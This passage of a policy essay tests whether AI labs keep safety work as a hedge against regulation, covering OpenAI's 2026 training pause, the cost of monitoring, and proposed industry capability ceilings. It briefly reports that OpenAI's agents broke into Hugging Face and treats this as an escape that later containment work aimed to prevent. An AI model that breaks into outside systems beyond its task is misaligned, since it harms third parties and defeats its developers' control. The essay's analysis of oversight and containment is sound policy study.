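The first period only partly fits the hypothesis. Labs greatly expanded their safety work, but they were also reacting to ChatGPT's success and the rapid progress that followed. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in early July 2023, before the White House commitments and months before Biden's executive order. It disbanded the team in May 2024, while California's legislature was still considering SB 1047. A lab that valued the team mainly as preparation for strict rules had a reason to keep it at least until the bill's fate was clear.

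The second period comes closest to a test, because the threat of federal regulation fell while models continued to improve. Labs loosened some promises but kept their testing teams and added safeguards, often because a model had become more capable. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In June, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. In December, Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI would create a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cybersecurity specialists. An advisory group takes little effort to set up, but the other measures required engineering work and probably turned away some legitimate users.

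These additions count against the idea that labs were preparing mainly for federal regulation. They are weaker evidence against hedging in general, because the EU's rules were approaching and California passed SB 53 that September. Keeping a testing team through 2025 also fits the option account, because the federal lull lasted about 17 months and, in the earlier example, a team was worth keeping through a lull of up to three years.

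In the third period, labs expanded the work that new laws required while dropping other commitments. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and two months later withdrew its promise to pause. This is roughly what the hedge hypothesis predicts, although Anthropic gave a different reason. But several of the largest additions to safety work in 2026 came after accidents.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

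The most expensive safety measure that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 followed two events. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra's early results were too strong for OpenAI to rule out that it could do either, but OpenAI had not concluded that it could.

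OpenAI described the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other experiments with Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

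OpenAI also gave a rare estimate of how much computing power a safeguard requires. It had begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and used models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that this took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. If the computing for that activity cost $1 billion a year, monitoring would cost about $200 million, as much as the hypothetical 200-person testing team. The cost of monitoring also rises as OpenAI runs more experiments, while the cost of the team stays about the same. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI had pledged to Superalignment.

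The product was delayed only briefly. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by September 1 OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On September 10, less than five weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on Astra.

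The accident best explains the timing and content of these measures. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It did this before getting the worrying results from Astra, and much of the later work went into preventing a similar escape. Such work protects OpenAI whatever the law requires, since agents that can break into another company may also be able to damage OpenAI's own systems.

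The threat of regulation probably added to OpenAI's reasons. After the government's interventions in June, a lab with an even more capable model had good reason to show officials, before a launch, that it was in control. OpenAI said it would have government agencies test Astra. The European Commission's enforcement powers had also taken effect on August 2.

OpenAI may also have had a legal duty to slow down. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development as the framework required. The framework was voluntary when OpenAI wrote it, but SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI could have argued that an unconfirmed result did not trigger the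 rule. The fine would also have been a poor reason to pause. If the idle chips cost $10 million a day, a two-week pause would cost $140 million, or 140 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Lawsuits or another sudden government intervention were bigger financial risks than the fine.

The pause is also consistent with OpenAI believing the danger was real, especially since it kept its largest run on hold after smaller ones had resumed. Publicity is a less convincing explanation. Announcing that a model might be dangerously capable can advertise it, and OpenAI gave the news to Axios first, but it could have gotten that attention without stopping any training.

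OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company's share sale would not happen in 2026, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay, and citing safety reflects better on a company than most of them would. It also had little need to hurry, as its annualized revenue had risen 20% between June and July.

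OpenAI seems to have paused again. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This may have been a continuation of the August measures, but OpenAI was also pausing training when David Robinson left around the start of October, which makes a second pause more likely.

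### Proposals to limit the whole industry

In November 2026, OpenAI began to argue for limits that would apply to every leading lab. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a ceiling based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

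According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019 and now tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, so perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until they met a specific milestone for monitoring their models.

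Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal on November 30. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to have safeguards ready before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with the company's own figures and two objections. Each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so the numbers are not comparable. Perplexity also misses what a model learns after it is trained to predict text. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If labs limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

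Hedging alone doesn't explain these proposals well, because a lab that was only preparing for rules would have no reason to suggest a ceiling on its own models. Concern about the danger, combined with competition, explains them better. If labs are in a race like the one Tan describes, a lab that wanted to slow down would look for an agreement that also bound its rivals.

The proposals could also help forestall a law. OpenAI's two essays name no outside body to verify the limits and no government to enforce them, and each lab would test itself, as Responsible Care's members did. Kaplan's reply is stronger on verification because it suggests placing outside evaluators inside labs. Lawmakers might still see either kind of voluntary agreement as a reason to wait.

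So far the proposals have not required the labs to give anything up. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. A limit set well above current models would also require no sacrifice for some time. A limit close to current models would be much better evidence of the labs' motives, because the leaders would have to stop while weaker rivals caught up.

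### How the four predictions fare

The option account implies four predictions about labs that keep doing safety work because of future regulation. The public record allows weak tests of only two of them.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending is modest and follows the regulatory threat | Untestable | Labs do not report safety spending separately |
| 2. Labs prefer flexible staff and tests, and build expensive compliance systems late | Supported, weakly | Anthropic adapted existing work for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect |
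| 3. After a lasting fall in the threat, labs close work that is useful mainly for compliance | Untestable | No lasting fall has occurred |
| 4. Work that is expensive to rebuild survives longer | Contradicted, weakly | OpenAI closed Superalignment after about ten months and kept its testing team |

Published policies are a poor measure of spending for testing the first prediction. Labs wrote more of them in 2025 despite the federal retreat, but a lab can add a policy while cutting the computing power needed to carry it out. Olson's headcount covers a single moment, so it cannot show a trend. Epoch AI's daily record of job postings could eventually show whether labs hire more safety staff after a bill passes, if the postings describe the work clearly enough.

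Anthropic's behavior supports the second prediction, but most labs with existing tests would have done the same, whatever their reason for having them. OpenAI's new monitoring system was expensive and no law specified it, but it is still consistent with the prediction, which allows for large early investments by labs with another motive. OpenAI had such a motive because it had just had a serious accident.

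The third prediction is about a lasting fall in the threat of regulation, but the federal retreat was brief and other governments made up for much of it. Under the same prediction, labs should preferably decide in advance when to close safety work. None of the OpenAI closures described earlier appears to have followed a published criterion for closing, which counts slightly against the idea that the company managed those teams as options.

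Whether the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team counts against the fourth prediction depends on how useful the team would have been under regulation. Specialists in controlling future models are hard to replace, so a lab hedging against strict rules would have kept at least its most experienced people. But if OpenAI expected only mild rules, it had little regulatory reason to keep the team, and the closure is weak evidence about hedging. OpenAI later promised to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, which might count as rebuilding. By then the threat of regulation had grown, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company, so either could have prompted the promise.

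### Causes that changed together

More capable models cause more serious accidents, earn more revenue and attract more attention from lawmakers, all within a few months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a major accident, a much stronger model and rapidly growing revenue, and it faced a newly interventionist government. A lab in that position might spend more on safety for any of these reasons. Higher revenue makes safety staff easier to afford, though it also makes each day of delay more expensive.

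The small number of labs makes the problem worse. Four labs over three periods give 12 observations, but the labs face mostly the same laws, so there are effectively only three levels of threat to compare. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has a similar difficulty comparing six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to labs' voluntary commitments. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but they also govern the most capable systems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of poor design from the effect of powerful AI.

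Differences between labs are more informative because they cannot come from a law that applies equally to all of them. OpenAI and xAI both have to follow SB 53, but by Olson's count OpenAI had at least 65 times as many safety staff. OpenAI has more customers to lose and faces more lawsuits, so being ready for regulation is probably worth more to it, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Leaders' beliefs, the researchers a lab wants to hire and decisions made years earlier probably explain much of the rest.

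Congress could create a better test by overriding state AI laws without replacing them with federal requirements. If labs then ended their compliance work over the next few years but kept the safeguards their customers value, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the hedge hypothesis. European rules would still apply, so the clearest evidence would come from work that only the American laws had required.
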